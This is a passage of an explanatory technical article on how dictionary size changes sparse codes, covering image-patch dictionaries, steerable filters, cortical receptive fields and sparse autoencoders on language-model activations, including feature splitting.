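# How dictionary size changes sparse codes of images and of neural network activations

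## Sparse dictionaries and what their size means

Sparse coding describes each data point, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few elements from a much larger set, called the dictionary. The other elements have a weight of zero. An algorithm learns the dictionary from the data.

The method came out of the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary on photographs of natural scenes and obtained small oriented edges at various positions and scales (*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*). These edges resemble the patterns that excite simple cells, a class of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Since 2023 a variant has become a common tool for examining language models, where the data points are activations, the vectors that a network computes at one of its layers.

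Anyone who trains a dictionary must first choose its size. Published sizes range from about a hundred elements for image patches to 34 million for a language model's activations. A large dictionary can contain kinds of elements that a small one lacks.

### The objective

Let $x$ be a data point, a list of $n$ numbers. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many data points:

$$E = \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} S(a_i)$$

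The vectors $d_1, \dots, d_M$ are the dictionary, and $M$ is its size. Each $d_i$ is also a list of $n$ numbers. The coefficient $a_i$ is the weight of $d_i$ in the sum for this $x$, so the coefficients change between data points while the dictionary stays fixed. The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and its reconstruction. The function $S$ penalizes nonzero coefficients, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the squared error.

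The most literal sparsity penalty is L0, the number of nonzero coefficients. Small changes to nonzero coefficients don't change this count, so gradient methods can't minimize it directly. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which corresponds to $S(a) = |a|$. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) reports qualitatively similar dictionaries from $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) derives the L1 penalty by seeking the most probable coefficients given the image, assuming that the noise is Gaussian and that each coefficient follows a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

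The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, it shrinks the coefficients, because it penalises their magnitude as well as their number. If $x$ is exactly $c$ times a single unit-length dictionary vector, minimising $(c-a)^2 + \lambda a$ gives $a = c - \lambda/2$, which is too small by $\lambda/2$ even though the code uses the right vector. Second, the penalty depends on the length of the dictionary vectors. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that scaling the coefficients down and the vectors up can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction or the number of active elements. The usual remedy is to force every dictionary vector to have length 1.

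When a dictionary has more vectors than the data have dimensions, many sets of coefficients rebuild the same point, and the sparse code is the set with the lowest penalty. Suppose the data lie in a plane and the dictionary has two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (1, 1) then has one exact code, with coefficients 1 and 1, so its L0 and L1 are both 2. If we add a third unit vector along the diagonal, roughly (0.71, 0.71), the point equals 1.41 times the new vector alone, so L0 falls to 1 and L1 to 1.41. Any blend of the two codes also rebuilds the point exactly, but using only the diagonal vector gives the lowest penalty, so the two original coefficients drop to zero. Enlarging the dictionary has therefore changed which vectors describe the same point.

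### Image patches and network activations

For images, $x$ is usually a whitened patch, meaning one filtered to even out the variance across spatial frequencies. Natural photographs have much more variance at low spatial frequencies (broad, gradual changes of brightness) than at high ones, so without whitening the squared error would mostly reflect the broad changes. A low-pass filter is applied as well to remove artefacts at the finest scale. Olshausen and Field took 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten filtered photographs of the American northwest and trained an image dictionary of 192 elements, here called atoms.

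Their training alternated between two steps. For each patch, an iterative search adjusted the coefficients with the atoms held fixed, and stopped when an iteration changed $E$ by less than 1 per cent. After every 100 patches, the algorithm moved the atoms a little in the direction that reduced the remaining error. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

The search can give an atom a coefficient of zero even when it matches a patch well, because an overlapping atom matches better. Whether an atom is active therefore depends on the other atoms in the dictionary. This makes the code a nonlinear function of the image, although the reconstruction is just a weighted sum of atoms.

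A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single calculation. It is a network with one hidden layer, and it computes all the coefficients at once:

$$a = \sigma(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i d_i + c$$

$W$ is a matrix with one row per element, $b$ and $c$ are constant vectors also learned in training, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ is a thresholding function whose outputs are never negative. Each element of an SAE, called a latent, has a direction $d_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction and a rule for when it is active. Its row of $W$, its entry in $b$ and the threshold determine that rule.

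Three thresholding functions are widely used. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adds an L1 penalty to push most of the others to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input, so the experimenter sets L0 directly and needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models. JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes values above it unchanged. Its training penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient.

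The single calculation takes little compute, which is why SAEs can be so large, but it loses accuracy. Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) measured the loss on synthetic data with a known dictionary, in 768 dimensions and with about 60 active elements per data point. They trained SAEs, froze the learned directions, and searched for better coefficients one data point at a time. With 3,072 true directions and a ReLU SAE, the search raised the correlation between estimated and true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98, and the share of variance explained from 0.66 to 0.89. With about 12,000 true directions, the same kind of SAE mostly failed to find the directions, and the search barely helped.

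That second result came from a fault in the training rather than a limit on dictionary size. When Choi and colleagues used the per-point search throughout training, along with two other corrections, they recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including the largest. Their data were idealised, with directions drawn randomly and independently, so the size of the loss on real activations may differ. Still, an image dictionary and an SAE differ in both how they find coefficients and what they describe, so either difference could explain a contrast between them.

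### More elements than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but for far more nearly perpendicular ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that neural networks use the nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features, meaning properties of the input, than they have dimensions. These features interfere with each other, because a reading along one feature's direction picks up part of another active feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this interference is rare and small when features are sparse, so a nonlinear decoder can suppress it.

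If that is right, a dictionary for activations needs more latents than the layer has dimensions. Image dictionaries often have more elements than the input has dimensions too. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field called a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input. Overcompleteness is the number of elements divided by that dimensionality.

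For images, the effective dimension can be much smaller than the number of pixels. A 16 by 16 patch has 256 pixels, but filtering leaves only about 100 independent dimensions, according to *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, 2009). The paper's largest dictionary has 1,024 atoms, so it is about 10 times overcomplete relative to the effective dimension, but only 4 times relative to the pixel count.

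Dictionaries for language models are much larger relative to the dimension of their input. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has activations of 768 dimensions. The largest SAE trained on them in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) has 98,304 latents, 128 times the number of dimensions. If the activations effectively occupy fewer than 768 dimensions, the true ratio is higher.

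These ratios are hard to compare directly for two reasons. First, image atoms usually take positive and negative coefficients, so one atom can stand for both a bright line on a dark ground and the reverse, while an SAE needs two latents to cover both signs of a direction. Second, some latents are never used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first released in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of up to 34 million latents on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million latents were alive in the largest of these SAEs; the rest were dead, meaning that they had not been active once in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a term to the loss that puts dead latents back to use, and only 7 per cent were dead in their own largest SAE, which had 16 million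 latents for GPT-4.

### What stays fixed when the size changes

A larger dictionary can reconstruct the data more accurately, use fewer active elements, or do some of both. An experimenter comparing sizes has to hold something constant, and that choice determines which of these improvements appears.

The simplest course is to keep the penalty weight $\lambda$ the same. Leask and colleagues did this with eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small:

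| Latents | Overcompleteness | Average L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As the dictionary grows to 6,144 latents, the error falls by 40 per cent, but each input also uses about nine more latents, so size alone does not account for the whole improvement. Beyond 6,144 latents, L0 hardly changes and the error keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts. The first doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by 0.50 and the last reduced it by 0.07.

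When L0 is held constant, as TopK allows, the whole benefit of a larger dictionary appears as lower error. Gao and colleagues warn that this comparison is not fair either, because a code with more latents to choose from can carry more information. Each active latent takes about 7 more bits to specify when it is picked from 98,304 latents than from 768. In their limiting case, an SAE with infinitely many latents and only one active at a time could assign a latent to every possible activation and rebuild each one perfectly, while revealing no structure. Low error at a fixed L0 is therefore weak evidence that a larger dictionary has found better elements.

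Image researchers have used two other conventions. Olshausen and colleagues fixed the share of active atoms at 10, 5 or 1 per cent for dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete. At 10 per cent, about 25 atoms are active in the smallest dictionary and about 100 in the largest, so accuracy varied widely across the nine combinations, with signal-to-noise ratios from 3.2 to 27 decibels. *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) fixed the signal-to-noise ratio instead. As overcompleteness approached 10, the dictionaries became more diverse and could reconstruct the images from codes with a lower L1 norm.

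The choice among these conventions matters because it affects which elements turn up. In the 2009 experiments, new families of atoms appeared when the dictionary grew, and also when the code had to be sparser.

For SAEs the dependence can be worse than a change of family. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs at different values of L0 on artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 5, every latent mixed in pieces of other features that were positively or negatively correlated with its own. Training produced these mixtures because they gave a lower error (2.73) than the correct dictionary did at the same L0 (4.88). At 18, many latents were correct and others were mixtures. A comparison of sizes at one fixed L0 can therefore rank a wrong dictionary above the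 correct one if that L0 is too low, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

Their artificial data has a correct dictionary size, because the experimenters built it from 50 features and an SAE with 50 latents can recover them all. Some researchers hoped that real networks would also have a correct size. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and, according to Leask and colleagues, conjectured that a large enough SAE might identify a set of "true features". Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

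Photographs have no obvious list of that kind. An edge can lie at any angle, and a larger dictionary can always cover the range of angles more finely (tiling). Larger activation dictionaries also divide broad latents into narrower ones (feature splitting), and a specific latent may activate in place of a general one that should have been active (feature absorption). It is an open question whether such changes bring a dictionary closer to matching a fixed list of elements in the data, or whether they would continue at any size.

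## How image dictionaries tile orientation, position and frequency as they grow

A straight edge in a patch of a photograph can have any orientation and position, but a dictionary has a finite number of atoms, so most edges fall between the atoms that resemble them best. Image dictionaries cover these continuous ranges by tiling them. A set of atoms tiles a range, such as the orientations from 0 to 180 degrees, if each atom responds to a small part of it, called a tile, and neighbouring tiles overlap and leave no gaps. Tiles can differ in width. A finer tiling has more tiles, closer together.

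The width of a tile is the atom's bandwidth. Orientation bandwidth is a range of angles. Researchers usually measure spatial frequency bandwidth in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency. If an atom has a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves, the highest frequency it responds to is about 2.8 times the lowest.

The dictionary of 192 atoms that Olshausen and Field trained in 1996 already spanned position, orientation and scale, much as hand-designed wavelet codes do. They sorted the atoms into high, medium and low spatial frequencies and plotted the position and orientation of each one. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, and the average atom was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. The training objective had no term for edges or tiling, so the arrangement came from the squared error, the sparsity penalty and the photographs.

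Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts. The parts were single pixels in one set, gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) in another, and Gabor functions (gratings that fade out under a bell-shaped envelope) in a third. Each time, the learned atoms matched the parts. The method can therefore recover a fixed list of elements when the images are made from one, but photographs have no obvious list of this kind.

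### A circle covered by n atoms

Suppose that the data are points on a circle of radius 1, with every direction equally likely. The dictionary has $n$ atoms, which are unit vectors spaced evenly around the circle, and their coefficients can't be negative. Take a point that lies at an angle $\varphi$ past one atom, where the next atom is at $2\pi/n$. These two atoms rebuild the point exactly if their coefficients are

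$$a_1 = \frac{\sin(2\pi/n - \varphi)}{\sin(2\pi/n)}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin(2\pi/n)}$$

and the L1 cost of the point is their sum:

$$a_1 + a_2 = \frac{\cos(\varphi - \pi/n)}{\cos(\pi/n)}$$

An exact code that uses only the two atoms nearest to a point on the circle has the lowest possible L1 norm. The atoms are the corners of a regular polygon, and non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 always give a point inside the polygon or on its boundary. The lowest L1 norm for a point on the circle is therefore the factor by which the polygon has to grow to reach that point. Every point on the boundary is a blend of two neighbouring corners, so the two nearest atoms are enough to achieve this minimum.

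The cost is 1 when the point coincides with an atom and rises to $1/\cos(\pi/n)$ halfway between two atoms. Averaging over all values of $\varphi$ gives

$$\text{mean L1} = \frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The table lists this average for four dictionary sizes. The last column is for a stricter code that can use only one atom per point, so it has some squared error.

| Atoms | Spacing | Highest L1 | Mean L1 | Mean squared error with one atom |
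|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.414 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.082 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.020 | 1.013 | 0.013 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.009 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

The mean L1 can't fall below 1, because unit vectors whose coefficients add up to less than 1 sum to a point inside the unit circle. For large $n$ the excess over 1 is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so each doubling of the dictionary removes about three quarters of it. Going from 4 atoms to 8 lowers the mean L1 by 0.218, and going from 8 to 16 lowers it by 0.042. The gains keep shrinking but don't stop at any $n$, so the data give no reason to prefer 16 atoms, or 24. To pick a size, an experimenter has to weigh the gain against a penalty on the number of atoms, which is roughly what Bayesian estimates of the best image dictionary size do.

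The gain also depends on the metric. An exact code uses two atoms for almost every point, whether the dictionary has 4 atoms or 4,000, so L0 doesn't improve. If the code can use only one atom, the error shrinks at nearly the same rate as the excess L1 as the dictionary grows.

As a point moves around the circle, one atom's coefficient falls while its neighbour's rises. Olshausen and colleagues describe the same behaviour for images. A single atom can represent a feature that matches it exactly, but most features lie between two or more atoms. When such a feature moves, the activity has to pass from one atom to the next. The coefficients of neighbouring atoms are therefore statistically dependent, even though the sparsity penalty treats every coefficient separately.

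Real edges are harder to cover than a circle because they vary in orientation, two coordinates of position and spatial frequency. Halving the spacing in one of these four ranges takes twice as many atoms, and halving it in all four takes 16 times as many. If a dictionary grows tenfold and the new atoms are spread evenly over the four ranges, the spacing in each becomes only about 1.8 times finer, so even a very large dictionary may tile them coarsely.

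### Steerable filters, which need only a few elements

Steerable filters can cover a continuous range of orientations without tiling it. A filter here is a small pattern of weights that a program compares with each part of an image, and it plays much the same role as an atom. *The design and use of steerable filters* (Freeman and Adelson, 1991) describes how to produce a filter at any orientation from a weighted sum of a few basis filters.

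The simplest case comes from Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*. Start with a round Gaussian spot, $e^{-(x^2+y^2)}$. Its derivative in the horizontal direction is $-2x\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)}$, a pattern with a bright side and a dark side that responds to vertical edges. The derivative in the vertical direction is the same pattern turned by 90 degrees. Calling these two patterns $G^{0°}$ and $G^{90°}$, the pattern at any other angle $\theta$ is

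$$G^{\theta} = \cos(\theta)\,G^{0°} + \sin(\theta)\,G^{90°}$$

At 30 degrees the weights are about 0.87 and 0.5. The formula is exact at every angle, so adding a third filter at 45 degrees would not improve its accuracy.

The weights $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ of this pair are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Two atoms whose coefficients can be negative are equivalent to four atoms with nonnegative coefficients, so the mean L1 of the steerable code is 1.273, as in the first row of the table. The code is already perfectly accurate, so a finer tiling can only lower its mean L1.

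Sharper filters need larger basis sets, and Freeman gives the exact number. Any such filter can be written as a sum of waves around the circle, $\sum_k c_k(r)\,e^{ik\phi}$, where $r$ and $\phi$ are the distance and angle from the filter's centre. The minimum number of basis filters is the number of terms in this sum that are not zero. The first derivative of a Gaussian varies as $\cos\phi$, which has two terms, so it needs two filters. The second derivative, which responds to lines rather than edges, has three. It can use copies of itself at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, with weights

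$$k_j(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 + 2\cos\big(2(\theta - \theta_j)\big)\big]$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle of copy $j$. To make the filter at 30 degrees, the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. All three filters are active and the L1 is 1.67. A sparse dictionary that happened to have an atom at 30 degrees would need just that one, with a coefficient of 1.

Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, extended the idea from orientation to position and scale. The standard wavelet transform, which uses exactly as many coefficients as the signal has samples, is sensitive to small shifts. If the signal is one of the wavelets, only one coefficient is nonzero. When Simoncelli and colleagues moved that signal by one sample, its energy spread over many coefficients at several scales. They called a transform shiftable if its coefficients at a finite set of positions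 determine the coefficient at any position in between.

Their condition for this resembles Freeman's. The number of positions must be at least the number of nonzero terms in the filter's Fourier series, and wavelet transforms with no spare coefficients generally have too few positions. Shiftability therefore requires overcompleteness, but the amount is fixed. The steerable pyramid, an image code with four orientations at every scale, has 5⅓ times as many coefficients as the image has pixels, not counting a leftover high-frequency image. The orientations contribute a factor of 4, and the scales contribute a factor of 4/3 because each coarser scale adds a quarter as many coefficients as the one before. A transform can't be shiftable in both position and scale if it keeps only a subset of samples in each, because a narrow range of frequencies requires a filter that is spread out in space.

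A steerable code can cover the continuous range of orientations with a fixed number of filters, beyond which more filters add no accuracy. For a sparse code on the circle, no $n$ is best because orientation is continuous and the sparsity penalty favors dictionaries with an atom close to each point. Adding atoms can always bring one closer. SAEs can similarly cover a continuous concept either with many narrow latents or with a small group that spans it.

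### How fully a large dictionary covers the patch

In 2009, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland studied how a dictionary trained on real photographs tiles orientation, position and frequency as it grows. They took about a million 16 by 16 patches from 50 natural images and first trained a dictionary of 100 atoms, one for each dimension left after filtering. They set the penalty to give a signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels, meaning a squared error of about 8 per cent of the variance. On average, 20 of the 100 atoms were active.

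The atoms in this baseline dictionary were localised and oriented, and resembled Gabor functions. When Olshausen and colleagues plotted each atom's spatial frequency bandwidth against its orientation bandwidth, the points formed one cluster, around 1.5 octaves and 40 degrees. The atoms differed mainly in position, orientation and size, as they would if copies of a single shape tiled the space.

They then trained nine larger dictionaries, at three degrees of overcompleteness and three shares of active atoms. The numbers of active atoms that follow from these settings are roughly:

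| Overcompleteness | 10% active | 5% active | 1% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 times | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 times | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Olshausen and colleagues examined the tiling in the largest dictionary with the sparsest code, which had 1,024 atoms, about 10 of them active per patch. Many of the atoms were ridges, which are long and thin and respond to a narrow range of orientations. They divided the ridges into six bands of orientation and arranged those in each band by position, measured across the ridge. The ridges appeared to cover both orientation and position fairly evenly, without obvious gaps.

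The ridges covered horizontal and vertical orientations more finely than oblique ones. Olshausen and colleagues expected this because the photographs were taken with the camera upright. On the circle, too, the best arrangement of atoms would be uneven if some directions were more common than others, since an atom reduces the loss more when many points lie near it. The spacing of the tiles therefore depends on the training photographs, and photographs taken at random tilts should produce more even spacing.

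The dictionary also contained unoriented spots, which Olshausen and colleagues call blobs. The centres of the blobs in the highest frequency band, the only band plotted, covered the whole patch fairly uniformly. The gratings were harder to assess because they differed in spatial extent, but on casual inspection they seemed to cover the range of frequencies and orientations only sparsely and incompletely.

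Olshausen and colleagues say they have no rigorous answer to whether each kind of atom tiles its range completely. Their evidence is plots of where the atoms are, and a region without a visible gap can still be poorly covered if the atoms are narrow. A stricter test would present edges at every orientation and position and measure the error and L1 of each code. If coverage were even, these measurements would show small, regular ripples like those on the circle, with a low at each atom and a peak halfway to the next. A gap would appear as a much higher peak.

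### New families of atoms

If a larger dictionary only tiled more finely, all its atoms would still be Gabor functions of similar shape. They might become narrower, but the plot of their bandwidths would still show one cluster. In the 2009 experiments the cluster broke up as the dictionary grew, and it also broke up when the share of active atoms fell. The split was clearest in the dictionary of 1,024 atoms at 1 per cent, where three families stood apart:

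- Ridges have a narrow orientation bandwidth and a broad spatial frequency bandwidth. They resemble pieces of a contour.
- Blobs respond about equally to all orientations and come in several sizes.
- Gratings consist of several parallel stripes and are narrow in both orientation and frequency.

The families aren't always easy to tell apart. Some atoms look like curved contours, but Olshausen and colleagues note that they could just as easily be large blobs cut off by the edge of the patch.

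Olshausen and colleagues think it plausible that ridges and blobs encode different structures. Ridges suit edges and contours, while blobs may suit corners, junctions and the ends of lines. A blob overlaps many ridges, but its coefficient stays at zero where a ridge fits better, so an active blob carries more specific information than a simple spot detector would. This interpretation rests mainly on the shapes of the atoms, and they did not check it against labelled corners or junctions.

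The circle example gives one reason for a growing dictionary to add new shapes. Going from 16 atoms to 32 lowers the mean L1 by only 0.01. Using one atom shaped like the whole structure in place of two perpendicular atoms can lower the L1 by 0.59, as the diagonal vector did for the point (1, 1) in the earlier example. Once a dictionary has tiled the common shapes finely, an atom for a rarer structure can therefore lower the mean L1 more than another tile would, even if the structure is dozens of times less common. Blobs also take fewer atoms to tile than ridges, because they have no orientation and vary only in position and size. This argument explains why new families might appear as a dictionary grows, but it can't predict the dictionary size at which they appear, which depends on how often each structure occurs in the photographs.

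When a dictionary grows tenfold, the number of edge detectors grows by less than that, because some of the added atoms belong to new families, such as blobs and gratings. The spacing of oriented atoms may therefore differ less between two dictionaries than the ratio of their sizes suggests.

### Separating size from sparsity and accuracy

The nine dictionaries differed widely in accuracy. The squared error was 0.2 per cent of the image variance at the best signal-to-noise ratio, 27 decibels, and 48 per cent at the worst, 3.2 decibels. Atoms trained under such different conditions might differ for reasons that have little to do with dictionary size.

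If the dictionary grows and the share of active atoms stays the same, the number of active atoms rises in proportion, and a patch should be easier to reconstruct. If the dictionary stays the same and the share falls, fewer atoms are active and the reconstruction gets worse. Olshausen and colleagues report that the cluster broke up in both cases, so a shortage of active atoms, a larger dictionary or poor reconstruction can't explain both results on its own. The experiment doesn't show the size of each effect, because no two dictionaries were deliberately trained to the same accuracy.

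Olshausen's 2013 experiments avoid part of this problem because they kept the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. Near 10 times overcompleteness, the atoms were more diverse and the L1 was lower. The coefficients also decayed more steeply, so the largest few accounted for more of the total. However, as in the circle example, finer tiling would lower the L1 even without new shapes, so the lower L1 doesn't by itself show that the new shapes are useful.

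Olshausen also tested the dictionaries on denoising, which means recovering an image from a copy with added noise. A sparse code can help here because a few atoms can fit image structure well but not random noise. Training directly optimised L1 but not denoising, so denoising is a fairer test of whether a larger dictionary describes images better. More overcomplete dictionaries performed only modestly better. That result fits the diminishing returns on the circle, although it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finer tiling and how much from the new families.

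Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, kept the dictionary size fixed and changed the sparsity penalty instead. One model was Olshausen and Field's original algorithm with the penalty $\log(1 + a^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale, which Rehn and Sommer call soft sparseness. This penalty is flat at zero, so shrinking an already small coefficient barely reduces it, and many coefficients stay small without reaching zero. Their own model used hard sparseness, which adds a fixed penalty $\theta$ for every active atom, however large its coefficient.

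A fixed penalty $\theta$ for each active atom creates a gap in the coefficients around zero. Rehn and Sommer added this penalty to half the squared error. An atom of unit length with coefficient $a$ can reduce the error term by at most $a^2/2$, so using it can lower the objective only if $|a| > \sqrt{2\theta}$. They set $\theta$ to 0.31 for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which puts the threshold at about 0.79. The learned code had a gap of nearly that width, with many coefficients at exactly zero and almost none just above or below it.

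Both dictionaries had three times as many atoms as the input had dimensions. Both contained edge detectors, but only the one with hard sparseness also contained blobs and atoms with many stripes. Rehn and Sommer attribute the difference to hard sparseness activating far fewer atoms on each patch. Training changes an atom only when it is active, so in their hard-sparseness model each atom learns from a small, closely matched set of patches. In the soft model an atom learns from many loosely related patches, which would tend to average out unusual shapes.

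They also tested whether the hard penalty was needed when choosing atoms, or whether they could delete small coefficients afterwards. They took soft codes, removed every coefficient below a threshold and readjusted the rest for the best reconstruction. With the same number of active atoms, their model reconstructed the patches significantly better than these trimmed codes did at every sparsity level they tried. The best small set of atoms for a patch is often not the set with the largest coefficients in a soft code.

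Rehn and Sommer's dictionary was three times overcomplete relative to the number of pixels, whereas the ten times at which Olshausen saw new shapes is relative to the effective dimensions left after filtering. For 16 by 16 patches, three times overcomplete means 768 atoms, compared with 1,024 in the largest dictionary of 2009. If Rehn and Sommer's filtering left about 100 effective dimensions, as Olshausen and colleagues' did, their dictionary was more than seven times overcomplete by the 2009 measure. Their result is therefore good evidence that the penalty matters at a given size, but weak evidence that a hard penalty produces the families in a small dictionary.

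### Comparison with neurons in the visual cortex

Rehn and Sommer chose their models' settings with biology in mind. Dario Ringach's measurements had shown that simple cells in the monkey's primary visual cortex respond to a wider range of patterns than the edge detectors of the 1996 model. Some prefer unoriented blobs, and others prefer several parallel stripes. Researchers compare the pattern that excites a cell, called its receptive field, with the atoms of a dictionary.

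Rehn and Sommer compared shapes by fitting a Gabor function to each atom and measuring the length and width of its envelope in cycles of the grating. Blobs are short and narrow, edge detectors are long and narrow, and patterns with many stripes are wide. The atoms learned with hard sparseness covered much the same range of shapes as 146 receptive fields recorded from monkeys, while those learned with soft sparseness covered only part of that range.

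The match is close partly because Rehn and Sommer picked the penalty weight that gave the best resemblance to the recordings. They did the same for the soft model, but no setting they tried produced the missing shapes. Their spot checks also suggested that small changes to the weight made little difference.

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, found similar diversity with a very different method. Their network encodes each patch with units that send brief spikes, as neurons do, instead of searching for the minimum of an explicit objective. Units with similar receptive fields learn to inhibit each other. Each connection changes according only to its own strength and the activity at its two ends. Each unit also adjusts its threshold so that it fires at a low average rate.

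Zylberberg and colleagues trained 1,536 units on 16 by 16 patches, or six units per pixel. Each unit, like an SAE latent, covers only one sign, so they regard their network as comparable to Rehn and Sommer's. Its receptive fields fell into three classes: small unoriented spots, Gabor-like patterns with several stripes, and long edge detectors. They could fit a Gabor function to 299 of the model's receptive fields and to 116 of the 250 macaque receptive fields in their data set. The model's receptive fields covered the full range of shapes found in those 116 macaque cells.

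Quite different learning rules can thus produce diverse shapes when few elements are active, so the families aren't specific to one algorithm. The network adds little evidence about the effect of size, because Zylberberg and colleagues found that training much larger networks took too much computation. They note that L1 dictionaries with four times as many elements as pixels had shown the same qualitative variety, but that nobody had yet compared those dictionaries quantitatively with measured receptive fields.

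The cortex is far more overcomplete than any of these models. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that about 100,000 neurons analyse the signals from a 14 by 14 array of input fibres, which is an overcompleteness of about 500. If all those neurons belonged to one sparse code, they could tile orientation, position and frequency much more finely than 1,024 atoms can, and could include families that no model of that size has learned. But many of them may have other functions, such as responding to motion, so the number doesn't directly measure how finely the cortex tiles still images.

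### When a larger dictionary keeps the same shapes

Motion gave Olshausen and colleagues a case in which the new families did not appear. In the second half of the 2009 work they trained on film and wanted the code to change smoothly from frame to frame. An ordinary sparse code changes abruptly, because a moving edge leaves one atom's tile and enters the next. They replaced single atoms with pairs, $d^R$ and $d^I$, which share an amplitude $\sigma$ and a phase $\alpha$. Each pair contributes

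$$\sigma\,\big(\cos(\alpha)\,d^R + \sin(\alpha)\,d^I\big)$$

This has the same form as the steerable pair of Gaussian derivatives, except that training determines the two patterns. The penalty applies to the amplitudes and their changes over time, but not to the phases. With 400 pairs trained on 20 by 20 patches from nature documentaries, the two patterns in each pair became versions of the same Gabor-like pattern, offset by a quarter of a cycle. Changing the phase then slides the pattern across the patch while the amplitude stays constant, so one pair can follow an edge over a short distance, which would otherwise require several atoms in turn.

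Olshausen and colleagues enlarged these paired dictionaries up to 4 times overcomplete, but the patterns remained Gabor-like, without ridges or blobs. They suggest this may be because the diverse families from still images don't suit a smooth description of moving ones. Another possible explanation is that the dictionaries were still too small, since the clearest families in still images came from a dictionary 10 times overcomplete with only 1 per cent of its atoms active. A paired dictionary of that size and sparsity would help to decide between the two explanations.

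## Feature splitting and composed latents in larger activation dictionaries

When an SAE grows, many of its latents become narrower. A narrow latent in the larger SAE can arise in three ways, which differ in how it relates to the latents of the smaller one:

- In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent and cover much the same inputs between them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for question marks, full stops and commas.
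- A novel latent stands for something that the smaller SAE did not represent and left in its reconstruction error.
- A composed latent stands for a combination of features that the smaller SAE represented separately. One latent for "blue square" can take the place of a latent for "blue" and a latent for "square".

A split latent therefore has one counterpart in the smaller SAE, a composed latent has two or more, and a novel latent has none. In practice, these categories can be hard to tell apart. For example, a latent for commas might be split from a broad punctuation latent, or it might be composed of "punctuation" and something specific to commas.

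### One base64 latent becomes three

Anthropic coined the term "feature splitting" in *Towards monosemanticity*, which compared SAEs of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer of a very small language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, which writes files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. This latent seemed to activate on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

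Two of the three latents were easy to interpret, since one was active mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded the strings that activated each latent most, only those for the third contained stretches of ASCII, the standard code for plain text.

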